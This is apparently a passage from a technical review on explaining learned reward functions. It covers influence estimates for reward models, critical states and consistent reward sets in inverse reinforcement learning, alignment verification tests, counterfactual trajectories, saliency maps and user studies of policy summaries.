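| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet (small image network) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-20 (20 layers) | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues argue that the modified question is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, which is plausible, since a mislabelled example stands out in the existing model. The modified question is less suitable for showing that the reward would have been different without a certain demonstration, because that is a claim about retraining, which these estimates hardly support for deep networks.

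Newer methods use the recorded steps of training, not only the final model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested two of them by leaving an example out of one training step and rerunning the rest. They found that existing formulas assume a simpler optimizer than the one most people use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation for GPT-2, a small language model, from 0.48 to 0.84. But the corrected method's correlation still ranged from 0.09 to 0.84 across models and learning rates. In one image network, lowering the learning rate 100-fold raised it from 0.09 to 0.79. Two people could therefore train similar models on the same data and get influence rankings of very different quality.

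None of these three studies tested a reward model. For now, it is safest to treat the estimates as a list of candidates and confirm the important ones by retraining.

### Reward models retrained on altered data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, ran the kind of control that Liu and colleagues left out. They trained a small reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, removed the comparisons with the most harmful estimated influence, and retrained from the same starting point. They then repeated the procedure, removing random comparisons instead. Removing 10% of the data gave the best result, a 1.5% improvement, which is not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

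Removing helpful examples had a much larger effect. Removing the 30% that the influence estimates ranked most helpful lowered accuracy to about 56%. A simpler score that leaves out H⁻¹ and only compares gradients was better at finding helpful examples, and removing its top 30% lowered accuracy to chance. It was no better than random at finding harmful examples. The choice of method may therefore depend on whether a viewer wants to see which examples helped the reward model or which ones harmed it.

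The strongest evidence so far involves reweighting many examples at once. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to stop a 9-billion-parameter reward model from favouring long and heavily formatted answers. They sampled many slightly different versions of the trained model and measured, for every training pair, whether versions that fit the pair better also did better on a benchmark. This measure, called susceptibility, is closely related to influence. They used it to calculate a new weight for each pair, then retrained the model.

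Accuracy on the hard questions, where the worse answer is longer or more formatted, rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. On the easy questions, where style points to the right answer, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, as intended, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The model also got much worse at judging answers to harmless questions that only sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs that had received unusual weights, and confirmed the cause with an ablation. This is close to how an explanation by training examples should work, because they identified specific examples as the cause of a fault and tested the claim with a further experiment. It doesn't show that the score of any single pair is accurate, because errors in individual scores can cancel out over thousands of pairs.

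### Influence on a policy

In robotics, most of this work measures how training examples influence what the robot does, without learning a reward. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each demonstration changes the expected return of a robot trained to copy the demonstrated actions. They label each of the trained robot's several attempts at the task +1 for success or −1 for failure, then estimate how much each step of a demonstration changed the likelihood of the robot's actions in those attempts. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Robots trained on less than a third of the data, selected this way, reached state-of-the-art results on a simulated benchmark.

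Lee and colleagues score each training demonstration by its influence on how well the robot predicts the actions in a few good demonstrations. Selecting demonstrations by these scores raised success rates by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on a real robot over other selection methods. Both results are good evidence that the scores find useful demonstrations, but not that these demonstrations would affect a learned reward.

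Removing a training example can change the learned reward considerably while barely changing behaviour. Suppose the driver who always merges behind a truck has one recording in which the slow vehicle with the large gap behind it is a van. Without that recording, a reward for trucks would fit the data as well as a reward for large gaps, so the learned reward could change. But on roads where every slow vehicle is a truck, the car would drive the same way under both rewards. A measure of influence based on performance on those roads would rank this recording near the bottom.

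Measuring influence on the reward can also miss a recording's importance. If two recordings had vans, removing either one would change the reward much less than removing the only one would, because the other would still be evidence against the reward for trucks. Each would look dispensable, although at least one of them is needed.

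## Demonstrated choices that rule out other rewards

The recording with the van matters because it rules out a reward for trucks, and we can define critical states in the same way. Each choice in a demonstration rules out the rewards under which another action would have been better. The rewards that are not ruled out by any recorded choice form the consistent reward set, which some papers call the behavioural equivalence class. A state is critical in this sense if ignoring the demonstrator's choice there would make the set larger.

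### Three junctions on a grid

Suppose someone walks to an exit across a grid of white and grey cells. Entering a white cell earns a reward of w, entering a grey one earns g, and there is no discounting. At each of three junctions, the walker has two routes to the same place:

| Junction | Route taken | Route refused | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 white cells | 1 grey cell | 3w ≥ g |
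| Z | 5 white cells | 1 grey cell | 5w ≥ g |
| Y | 1 white cell | 2 white cells | w ≥ 2w, so w ≤ 0 |

We can plot every possible reward as a point (w, g). The points that satisfy each inequality lie on one side of a line through the origin, in a region called a half-space. The consistent reward set is the wedge where the three half-spaces overlap. When w is −1, the wedge contains every point with g ≤ −5.

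X is redundant because it follows from Y and Z. Y shows that white cells don't have a positive reward, so three of them are at least as good as five. Z shows that five white cells are at least as good as the grey one, so three must be as well. Y and Z are both critical. Without Z, the reward (−1, −4) would be allowed. Without Y, (1, 2) would be allowed, and under that reward the walker should go out of their way to step on white cells.

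X is redundant only because of the other two. Without Y, X would be the only choice that rules out (1, 4), since four points for the grey cell is more than three white cells are worth but less than five white cells are worth. Two junctions like Z would each look redundant, as the two recordings with vans did, so an algorithm has to remove redundant choices one at a time and recheck the rest after each removal.

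### Large gaps and close calls

The decision gap, which is the value of the best action minus the average, selects different junctions. The table shows the gaps under three rewards that all fit the walker's choices:

| Junction | Critical for the set? | Gap with (−1, −20) | Gap with (−10, −200) | Gap with (−1, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | No | 8.5 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Z | Yes | 7.5 | 75 | 0.5 |
| Y | Yes | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

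Suppose the true reward is (−1, −20) and the threshold is 1. The decision gap then selects X, which rules out nothing new, and Z, but misses Y, the only evidence that white cells have a negative reward. Multiplying the reward by ten leaves the best routes unchanged, but all three junctions now pass the threshold. With a reward of (−1, −6), only the redundant junction X passes.

Huang and colleagues' fixed quota of 10% avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of the states unchanged. The quota doesn't help with the difference between (−1, −20) and (−1, −6), which comes from the learner's choice among rewards that fit equally well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing the one that best separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. This rule tends to produce large gaps, whether or not the demonstrator cared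 that much.

In this example, the two measures rank the junctions in opposite orders. A choice's distance from a tie is the difference in value between the two routes divided by the size of the difference in their cell counts. Under (−1, −20), this distance is 1.0 at Y, 2.9 at Z and 5.4 at X. The choice nearest to a tie on this scale is always critical, unless another choice gives exactly the same line. This is because moving the reward straight towards the nearest line and just past it produces a reward that conflicts with that choice but still fits all the others, whose lines are further away. So the choices that reveal most about a reward are often close to ties, and requiring a large decision gap is designed to exclude such choices.

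### The same condition for any linear reward

Most rewards have more than two features, and a choice can affect everything that happens afterwards. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights θ, each demonstrated action a in a state s gives one inequality for every alternative b:

θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the expected discounted count of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the demonstrator's policy. At X, the two counts differ by 3 white cells and −1 grey cell, which gives 3w − g ≥ 0. A ranked pair of trajectories gives an inequality of the same form, using the preferred trajectory's features minus the other's, so the same redundancy check works on preferences.

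Ng and Russell's original result doesn't need features. It gives every state its own reward, listed in a vector R, and a policy π is optimal if this holds for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by a.

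Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a grid of six cells, one of them grey, with a discount factor of 0.9. If w and g are the rewards for white and grey cells, two inequalities define the whole set of rewards that fit the optimal policy: w ≤ 0 and 2.539w ≥ g. The number 2.539 is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³, so without discounting it would be 3, as at X. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the walker must choose whether to go round the grey cell, establishes both inequalities. Another demonstration, also optimal, shows only that neither kind of cell has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white, so a person who sees it can't tell whether the walker minds grey cells at all.

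### Picking the most informative demonstrations

This way of choosing demonstrations comes from research on teaching. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) sampled reward weights at random within fixed bounds, counted how many fitted the demonstrations so far, and then added the demonstration that ruled out the most. On their maps, the chosen routes started near points where two options were almost equally good. In a task where one kind of ground cost more to cross, the algorithm picked a single route, starting where a long detour was barely worthwhile. With randomly chosen starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well in two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

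Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people to teach a simulated robot. Half of them read a hint that a path is more informative if the alternatives near its start are also good options. Only 5 of the 40 people without the hint gave an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of the 40 who read it, so most people evidently don't look for choices between similarly good options unprompted. The hint lowered the remaining uncertainty about the reward in all four tasks, but with only ten people per group in each task, the difference was significant in just one. The paper's text and table differ on which one.

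Brown and Niekum point out a flaw in counting random weights. Suppose crossing five white cells is exactly as good as crossing one grey cell, and the demonstrations include both routes. The two inequalities then force g = 5w. The remaining rewards lie on a line, which has no area, so the algorithm measures no remaining uncertainty and stops. But w could still be positive or negative, so the demonstrations haven't established whether to seek out cells or avoid them.

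Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't measure area. It starts from a known reward and works out which inequalities a learner has to see:

1. Compute the best policy for the reward, and the expected feature counts for each action in each state.
2. Write down all the inequalities that define the consistent reward set.
3. Remove the redundant ones. For each inequality, a standard optimisation method (linear programming) checks whether any reward could violate it while satisfying the others. If none could, the inequality goes.
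4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one establishes.
5. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until none are missing.

On the white-and-grey grid, SCOT would drop X and look for demonstrations that pass Y and Z. If one route passes both, SCOT would show only that route.

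Greedy selection doesn't always give the shortest list of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum describe their algorithm, SCOT, as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation, or about 63% of the optimum. That is the usual guarantee for covering as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. SCOT tries to cover every inequality with as few demonstrations as possible, and the standard guarantee for that problem is weaker. With ten inequalities, the list could in the worst case be almost three times as long as necessary.

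It did well in practice. Brown and Niekum tested it on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. They gave the pairs to an IRL algorithm and counted how often the resulting policy chose a wrong action:

| Selection method | Pairs shown | States with a wrong action | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7 | 10.1% | None |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | Nearly 3 hours |
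| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

Random selection is the fairest comparison because it used about as many pairs, and it led to 15 times as many wrong actions. Cakmak and Lopes's method showed half as many pairs because it stopped too early. Removing redundant inequalities cut the list by three quarters with almost no loss, but 17 pairs is still a lot for a person to study in a world of 81 cells.

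A learner can infer more from the same demonstrations if it takes into account that someone chose them to be informative. Brown and Niekum built a learner that also compares the demonstrations with what a good teacher would have shown under each candidate reward. In one example, an agent moves along a row of orange, white and black states, and a single demonstration fits several policies. If the reward favored black over the other colors, a good teacher would have shown the agent walking the whole row to reach black. Since the teacher didn't, the learner assigns that reward a lower probability. A person looking at selected states could reason the same way, but only if they knew the selection rule.

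### A driving test for agents

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) adapted the method from teaching a reward to testing an agent. They wanted a short test, like a driving test, that shows whether an agent's behaviour is optimal under the tester's reward.

Being in the consistent set isn't enough for a reward to pass. The set always contains the zero reward, and it also contains (−1, −5), which makes the two routes at Z equally good, so an agent with that reward might take the grey cell. Brown, Schneider and colleagues therefore require strict inequalities, so that every action the tester considers wrong is also worse under the agent's reward. This kind of test can be exact if the agent can reveal its reward weights or compare trajectories. In a small grid with a goal, white cells and water, two comparisons were enough. One checked that the agent prefers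 finishing to crossing more white cells, and the other that it prefers crossing white cells to crossing water.

Often the tester can only ask what the agent would do in a given state. No finite number of such questions can prove that an agent is aligned, because an agent that acts at random might happen to give the right answers. The team compared three ways to choose the states. They generated grids of different sizes with different numbers of features, and created 50 misaligned agents by drawing random rewards and computing the best policy for each:

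| States in the test | Number of questions | Misaligned agents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decision gap above 0.2 | Most | Few, but more at higher thresholds |
| Every state along SCOT's demonstrations | Fewer | Almost none |
| States behind the non-redundant inequalities | Fewest | Some |

The number of states with a large decision gap grew with the size of the grid, even though the reward was no more complex. A bigger grid has more cells beside the water, for example, and each has a large gap for the same reason. The number of non-redundant inequalities grew with the number of features, which makes more sense for a test of the reward. However, the comparison slightly disadvantages the decision gap, because this test used every state above the threshold. Grouping similar states into ten clusters, as Huang and colleagues did, would have kept the number fixed.

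The shortest test passed some misaligned agents because a single action is only a rough check of an inequality. The inequality compares everything that follows each action, but an agent can take the right first step and then head towards something else. SCOT checks the agent's action at every state along a route, so it is more likely to catch this.

The agents may also have been easy to catch, since their rewards were random. A reward learned from demonstrations usually fits those demonstrations already. An agent with the reward (−1, −6) would give the right answer at X, Y and Z.

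Brown, Schneider and colleagues considered asking the agent for its own list of critical states and checking whether it matches the tester's, which is closer to what a person does when looking at a policy's critical states. They rejected this test because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. An agent with the reward (−10, −200) would list all three junctions and a tester with (−1, −20) only two, although they agree about every route. The threshold would need separate tuning for each. The tester therefore uses only their own list and checks how the agent would act in those states. For the same reason, two learned rewards can have different critical states by the decision-gap measure even when they lead to the same behaviour.

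The team also built a test from preferences in a driving simulator, where the tester had no reward function to start from. They collected comparisons of pairs of trajectories, then removed duplicates, redundant comparisons and those where the estimated difference in return was below a tolerance. With simulated answers, one test needed only 6 of 100 comparisons to classify every reward correctly. In a pilot study with the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. They decided which rewards were truly aligned in that study by checking whether one trajectory looked reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified. The simulated result is still encouraging for explanation, since six comparisons are few enough to show someone.

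### A new junction

Even a full set of critical states describes the reward only as far as the demonstrator's choices distinguish it from other rewards. The rewards (−1, −20) and (−1, −6) lead to the same choices at X, Y and Z, so recording more walks past those junctions wouldn't tell them apart. At a new junction with a choice between 8 white cells and 1 grey cell, the first reward makes the white cells better (−8 against −20), while the second makes the grey cell better (−6 against −8).

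The three choices also set no upper limit on the penalty for crossing a grey cell. Setting one would require a junction where the walker crosses a grey cell, for example to avoid 25 white cells. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) uses a sequence of demonstrations to teach people the size of a robot's penalty for crossing mud. One of the demonstrations sets a lower limit on the penalty. People are then asked to predict the robot's route.

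In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare two grids with the same features and the same true reward but different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but some rewards that fit the second don't fit the first. Someone who learned the reward from the second grid alone could therefore act suboptimally in the first. They also prove that no amount of feedback from an environment can determine the reward if its features never vary in some direction in which another environment's features do.

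To fix this, they extended SCOT so that it first picks the environments that add the most new inequalities, then picks the feedback within them. They tested it on 50 small grids, ten of which they held back. Rewards taught this way led to optimal behaviour in the held-back grids. Rewards learned from the same number of queries, drawn at random from all the teaching grids, did substantially worse.

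The kind of feedback also affects how many rewards remain consistent with it. With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest consistent set, because each one implies many inequalities. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest set, because they can also rank two routes that no good walker would take. On our grid, one comparison between 8 white cells and 1 grey cell would rule out (−1, −6), so nobody would need to find such a junction and walk past it.

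If the tester can build any environment, two are enough to test the agent's reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues put the agent in each state in turn and let it either stay there or accept a gamble between the best and the worst state. Suppose a state's true reward is 0.6, on a scale where the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. In one environment the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best state, and the agent should stay. In the other it offers 65%, and the agent should gamble. If it does both, its reward for that state lies between 0.55 and 0.65. The test needs only two environments, but the agent has to make both choices for every state. Unlike natural demonstrations, the test therefore includes a close choice for every part of the reward.

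### Known features and a careful demonstrator

All of this, including SCOT's guarantee, assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. But people are most likely to make mistakes in close calls, which also reveal the most about a reward. Suppose the walker follows the exponential rule from the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward (−1, −20). The two routes at Y differ by only one point, so the walker will take the longer one 27% of the time. At X, the routes differ by 17 points, so a mistake is practically impossible. If the only recording of Y shows the longer route, the inequality flips to w ≥ 0. The true reward is no longer in the set, and the learner may conclude that walking on white cells is rewarded.

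Influence is less affected by mistaken choices. It includes the factor 1 − P, the probability that the model gives to the answer the person did not choose, which is 0.27 at Y and almost zero at X. Influence therefore also ranks Y as more important, but a mistaken choice at Y only shifts the learned reward and doesn't exclude the right one. The drawback is that influence doesn't produce a definite set of surviving rewards to show.

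The other main assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features known to everyone involved. Brown, Schneider and colleagues reply that these features can be as complex as necessary and can even come from the last hidden layer of a neural network.

Work since 2021 has relaxed these two parts of the framework less than others. Larian and colleagues add several environments and types of feedback, but keep linear rewards and an expert teacher. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts SCOT to people, who may not reason like an IRL algorithm, by adding easier demonstrations before the most informative ones. It still assumes that people know every feature and lack only the weights, as does *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also keeps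 the linear reward.

The suggestion about hidden layers could be applied to Zhang and Kashima's model. Its return is θ · c(τ), so once the network has learned the trajectory vectors c(τ), every ranked pair gives a linear inequality for θ. We could then look for the pairs that rule out rewards the other pairs allow. This follows from the equations, but Zhang and Kashima didn't try it. One obstacle is that their simulated labels contain random errors, so among 5,000 pairs some would probably contradict each other and leave only the zero reward. Another is the number of features. If each trajectory vector has 100 entries, then 100 pairs with linearly independent differences are all critical, because none of their inequalities follows from the rest. The result could be a list of 100 comparisons that each limit the weights of unnamed features.

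## Turning selected states into something a person can read

A selected state is only a picture or a row of numbers. A heavily weighted frame from BeamRider might contain the player's ship, a missile, two enemies, the lives counter and a flicker. The weight shows a viewer that the frame matters a lot, but not which of these things makes it matter, or whether the model rewards or penalises it. Whoever builds the explanation has to add that information and consider how viewers will interpret it.

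### Neighbouring frames, rewards and near-duplicates

A single frame doesn't show whether a missile is approaching or moving away, so Zhang and Kashima looked at each top BeamRider frame with the frames just before and after it. The selected frame may also miss the event that matters, as it did with the late penalties for losing a ship. A longer clip is more likely to include that event, but it also includes more possible causes.

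The viewer also needs the state's reward, but the raw number is hard to interpret because the zero point and scale of a learned reward are largely arbitrary. It is safer to show how much the reward differs from that of an ordinary state. In the earlier BeamRider example, losing a life is 1.8 points worse than open space, and being near an enemy is 1.6 points better. Adding 2 points to every state's reward would leave both differences unchanged. Multiplying every reward by ten would change the differences but keep their ratio the same.

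Near-duplicates waste space, so Huang and colleagues clustered their states, and Amir and Amir let a new clip replace only its closest match. Zhang and Kashima did not try this for a reward, but it would make sense to cluster frames by the reward model's codes and show several frames from each cluster that look different to a person. If one cluster contained an exploding ship, an exploding enemy and an empty screen, all with flicker, the viewer could work out what they have in common.

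### Saliency maps on the reward network

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used two kinds of saliency map to find which parts of an image a learned reward depends on. A gradient map shows how much the reward would change if each pixel changed very slightly. To make an occlusion map, they hid one region at a time and measured the change in reward, much as Brown and colleagues did with BeamRider.

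In one gridworld, the reward network received two images, one from before the agent's move and one from after. The maps showed that the network relied mostly on the second image, which a set of selected states could not have shown. This reliance suggested that the network had learned its own way of computing the reward.

Michaud and colleagues use saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then test them with hand-made inputs. These inputs take longer to build but give a more detailed understanding. For BeamRider, a tester could change only the lives counter in a frame and check whether the reward changes.

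*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) gives reasons for the same caution, though it studies policies. A saliency map highlights pixels, but people usually use it to make claims about objects, such as a ball or an enemy. To make these claims, they guess what the network must have represented to produce both the map and the behaviour. The images altered to make a saliency map may also be unfamiliar to the network, as masked states can be.

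### A second trajectory for comparison

Wehner and colleagues explain a learned reward with pairs of short trajectories, called counterfactual trajectory explanations. Both trajectories start in the same state but follow different actions, and the viewer sees the average reward per step for each. Wehner and colleagues alter whole trajectories because changing a single state could produce one that no sequence of actions can reach. Adding a constant to the reward also doesn't change the difference between the two averages.

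In the paper's example, a car gets a reward of 4 if it drives straight on and 2 if it swerves. A viewer can guess that the reward penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane. The car does both in this pair, so the viewer would need another pair to tell which one lowers the reward.

A computer can generate a huge number of such pairs, so the method scores each one on six criteria and adds up the scores with weights:

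| Criterion | What the score favours | Weight in the most informative set |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward | 0.98 |
| Proximity | A counterfactual close to the original | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |
| Diversity | A length and starting time unlike those of earlier pairs | 0.58 |
| State importance | A start where the policy strongly favours some actions | 0.53 |
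| Realisticness | A counterfactual with a higher reward than the original | 0.30 |

Some of these measures only roughly capture what they are named for. Diversity accounts for length, timing and whether the reward went up or down, but not what happens, so two "diverse" pairs could show the same event. Realisticness is based on the assumption that an agent trained on the reward would produce high-reward trajectories, so the swerving car would score badly even though that comparison is useful. State importance is Huang and colleagues' entropy measure, which depends on how the policy was trained.

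The search for good pairs adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs:

1. Take a state from the original trajectory as the starting point.
2. Pick a promising or little-explored continuation and add one action to it.
3. Finish the continuation with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step, and score the resulting pair.
4. Use the score to update the estimates for the actions that led there. After ten rounds, commit to the best next action and go back to step 2, until the counterfactual ends.
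5. Do the same from every other state in the original, and keep the pair with the highest score.

To save time, the search prunes actions that the trained policy would take with a probability of 0.3% or less, so if the reward is wrong about something the agent has learned never to do, the search is unlikely to show it.

Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a neural network that stood in for a human viewer. The agent acts in a grid that represents a burning building, where it rescues seven people and fights the fire. The researchers learned a reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations, generated pairs, and trained the stand-in on 800 of them to predict the rewards. The stand-in received 46 hand-made features, such as the time spent using an item or the average distance from an object, instead of the grid itself.

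They then compared its predictions with the learned reward on 600 new pairs, using a correlation that ignores differences in scale and zero point. Training on pairs from the tree search gave the highest correlation, but it did not exceed 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in the rewards. A simpler method, which deviates from the original three times and then follows the policy, did significantly worse (p < 0.001), and random pairs did much worse. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, and the simpler method took 5.

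Across the 30 sets of weights tested, pairs tended to be more informative when validity had a high weight. Sparsity had little effect or a slightly negative one, and its high weight in the best set may be due to chance. A person may need short trajectories more than a network does, because people can compare only a few features at once.

The test shows that well-chosen pairs contain more usable information about the reward than random ones. It is unclear how much a person would learn from them. The stand-in was given 800 pairs with ready-made features, while a person might see ten and would have to work out the features alone. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no people and only one learned reward. That reward was also noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike, which would confuse a human viewer too.

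### Viewers who infer a goal and viewers who copy

A viewer has to generalise from a few samples. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two models of how viewers might do this. In the first, the viewer infers a reward from the samples and predicts that the agent will act to maximise it. In the second, the viewer finds the sample most similar to the new state and assumes that the agent would do the same again.

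The best samples depend on whether the viewer infers a reward or copies the actions shown. For viewers who infer a reward, Lage and colleagues chose trajectories with SCOT, modified to fill a fixed number of states. For viewers who copy, they repeatedly added the state whose action would most reduce the viewer's errors in other states.

They simulated both viewers in a gridworld with five kinds of tile, a small Pac-Man game, and a simulator of HIV treatment with six blood measurements and two drugs. A viewer generally predicted the agent best from a summary made for that kind of viewer. There were exceptions. In Pac-Man, for example, the reward-inferring viewer did about as well with either summary. The table shows how often simulated viewers predicted the right action in unseen states, for the four summaries that the team went on to show to people:

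| Summary made for | Gridworld, copying viewer | Gridworld, inferring viewer | HIV, copying viewer | HIV, inferring viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copying viewer | 63% | 20% | 89% | 44% |
| An inferring viewer | 24% | 91% | 76% | 91% |

Guessing would give 20% in the gridworld, so the wrong summary was almost useless there.

The user study had 147 participants. Each saw one summary from one domain and predicted the agent's action in nine other states. In the gridworld domain, participants saw the whole grid, with arrows for the actions. In the HIV domain, they saw bar charts of the blood measurements with the treatment written above, and the researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. Afterwards, participants described how they made their predictions.

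In the HIV task, 78% of people described copying from similar cases, and only one person described anything like inferring a reward. People who saw the summary made for copying were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing (p < 0.001). In the gridworld, 27% described inferring a reward, 15% described copying, and the other answers were too vague to classify. People there were about equally accurate with either summary (38% and 37%), but those who described inferring a reward were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying.

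The HIV result probably exaggerates how much a mismatch lowers scores. With the wrong summary, the simulated copying viewer scored 33% on the nine test questions but 76% on all unseen states. The two groups also saw different displays. One saw twelve separate cases, and the other saw four runs of three consecutive states, and the states within a run are likely to resemble each other.

Lage and colleagues measured how well people predicted a policy, but for explaining a reward, how people made their predictions matters more than how accurate they were. A viewer who copies the actions they were shown may predict the agent well in familiar states without forming any idea of what it is rewarded for, and most people copied when the data were unfamiliar. Viewers who look for a goal may still find the wrong one. Some gridworld participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen,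 although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile colour.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* adds evidence on strategies from a study in which 39 people learned how two grid-world robots behave. One robot delivers packages. The other travels to a destination and can sometimes ride a skateboard, which lowers the penalty for each move. Everyone saw the same correct demonstrations and practised on the same new grids. One group only predicted the robot's route, and another also explained its predictions. The third saw a wrong route that earlier learners had often chosen, then explained the error and corrected it. The wrong and right routes form a pair much like a counterfactual trajectory explanation, but without the rewards.

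The study measured how well people predicted the robots' routes, immediately and a day or so later, so it too concerned a policy. None of its six hypotheses was supported. The abstract reports that wrong examples and self-explanation improved retention, but the change in scores between the two tests did not differ significantly across conditions (p = 0.59 for correct answers). Only 30 people returned for the second test, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

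Of the 25 people who had to explain their reasoning, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and only two mainly copied. Together with the gridworld results of Lage and colleagues, this suggests that people look for a goal when a task resembles a journey with good and bad places on the way, though they may not when looking at a chart with six bars.

### Accepting or rejecting an explanation

A viewer can also judge whether the reward depends on the right features of a state. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car that has learned from recordings to stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The learned reward might depend on pedestrians, on pedestrians with dogs, on either pedestrians or dogs, or on any object in the road. All four give the same penalty for failing to stop in this scene, so a viewer can't tell which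 is right from a picture of the scene and its reward. If the reward depends on pedestrians with dogs, the car may not stop for a dog on its own.

The missing information is how much each feature contributes. A later summary, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024), explains this scene with a reward of −0.1 and attributes 0.50 to the combination of pedestrian and dogs, 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs and 0.10 to other objects. A tester can see that dogs alone count for little and reject the explanation, even though the recordings contain no dog without an owner.

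If the tester rejects an explanation, the system shows a second one, based on another reward consistent with the recordings, and the tester picks the better of the two. The system then updates the reward and repeats the test until the tester accepts every explanation.

Mahmud and colleagues compared three types of explanation: the gradient of the reward, including its signs; LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the rewards of similar states; and a saliency map, which shows only the size of each gradient component. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single correct gradient reveals the whole reward. On the grid with white and grey cells, a saliency map would show a reward of (−1, −20) as (1, 20), which fits four different rewards. With ten features, a saliency map would fit 1,024.

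A linear reward also has the same gradient at every state, so it doesn't matter which state the tester sees. The choice matters for a neural network because its gradient can vary between states.

The experiments covered five domains, each with a misleading gap or coincidence in the training data. In LavaLand, for example, the recordings contained no lava, and in CoinRush, coins and enemies always had the same colours. The table shows the average reward of agents in new situations after the tester had ranked pairs of explanations:

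| Domain | No explanations | Gradient | LIME | Saliency map | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Route planning | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients worked best overall. In every domain except CoinRush, they also led to the most accurate predictions of which of two new trajectories was better. Saliency maps did well when the only question was which feature mattered, as in WaterWorld, where the reward could depend on the water or on its location. In DogWalk, they showed that dogs mattered but not whether stopping for them was good, and the agent did far worse than with no explanations.

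The testers were almost certainly not people. Mahmud and colleagues report no participants and assume that the tester's answers are accurate. Each figure in the table is an average over 60 runs of 64 or 256 rankings each, so human testers would have had to make thousands of judgements per figure. The results show how much information the explanations contain for a tester who makes no mistakes. A person might overlook a small number next to "dogs", or not know what the number should be.

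The tests used states from the training data, chosen at random or by the tester. An earlier version, *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), suggests choosing states automatically with a method for summarising policies. Both versions leave finding critical states to future work. States with large weights in Zhang and Kashima's model would be natural candidates. A tester could then see an important state along with the features that make it important.

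### Naming the feature in words

Two studies from 2026 added something simpler still, a sentence that names the feature in question. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The robot had learned its reward from demonstrations that neglected one feature, the distance to a laptop or to a person. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot perform a movement based on that reward, or heard it name the feature it was uncertain about.

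Watching the robot often didn't show participants what was wrong with the reward. Those who saw the movement frequently focused on the wrong feature, while those who heard the right feature's name overwhelmingly focused on it. Any explanation that consists only of samples may have the same problem, although the sample here was a single movement.

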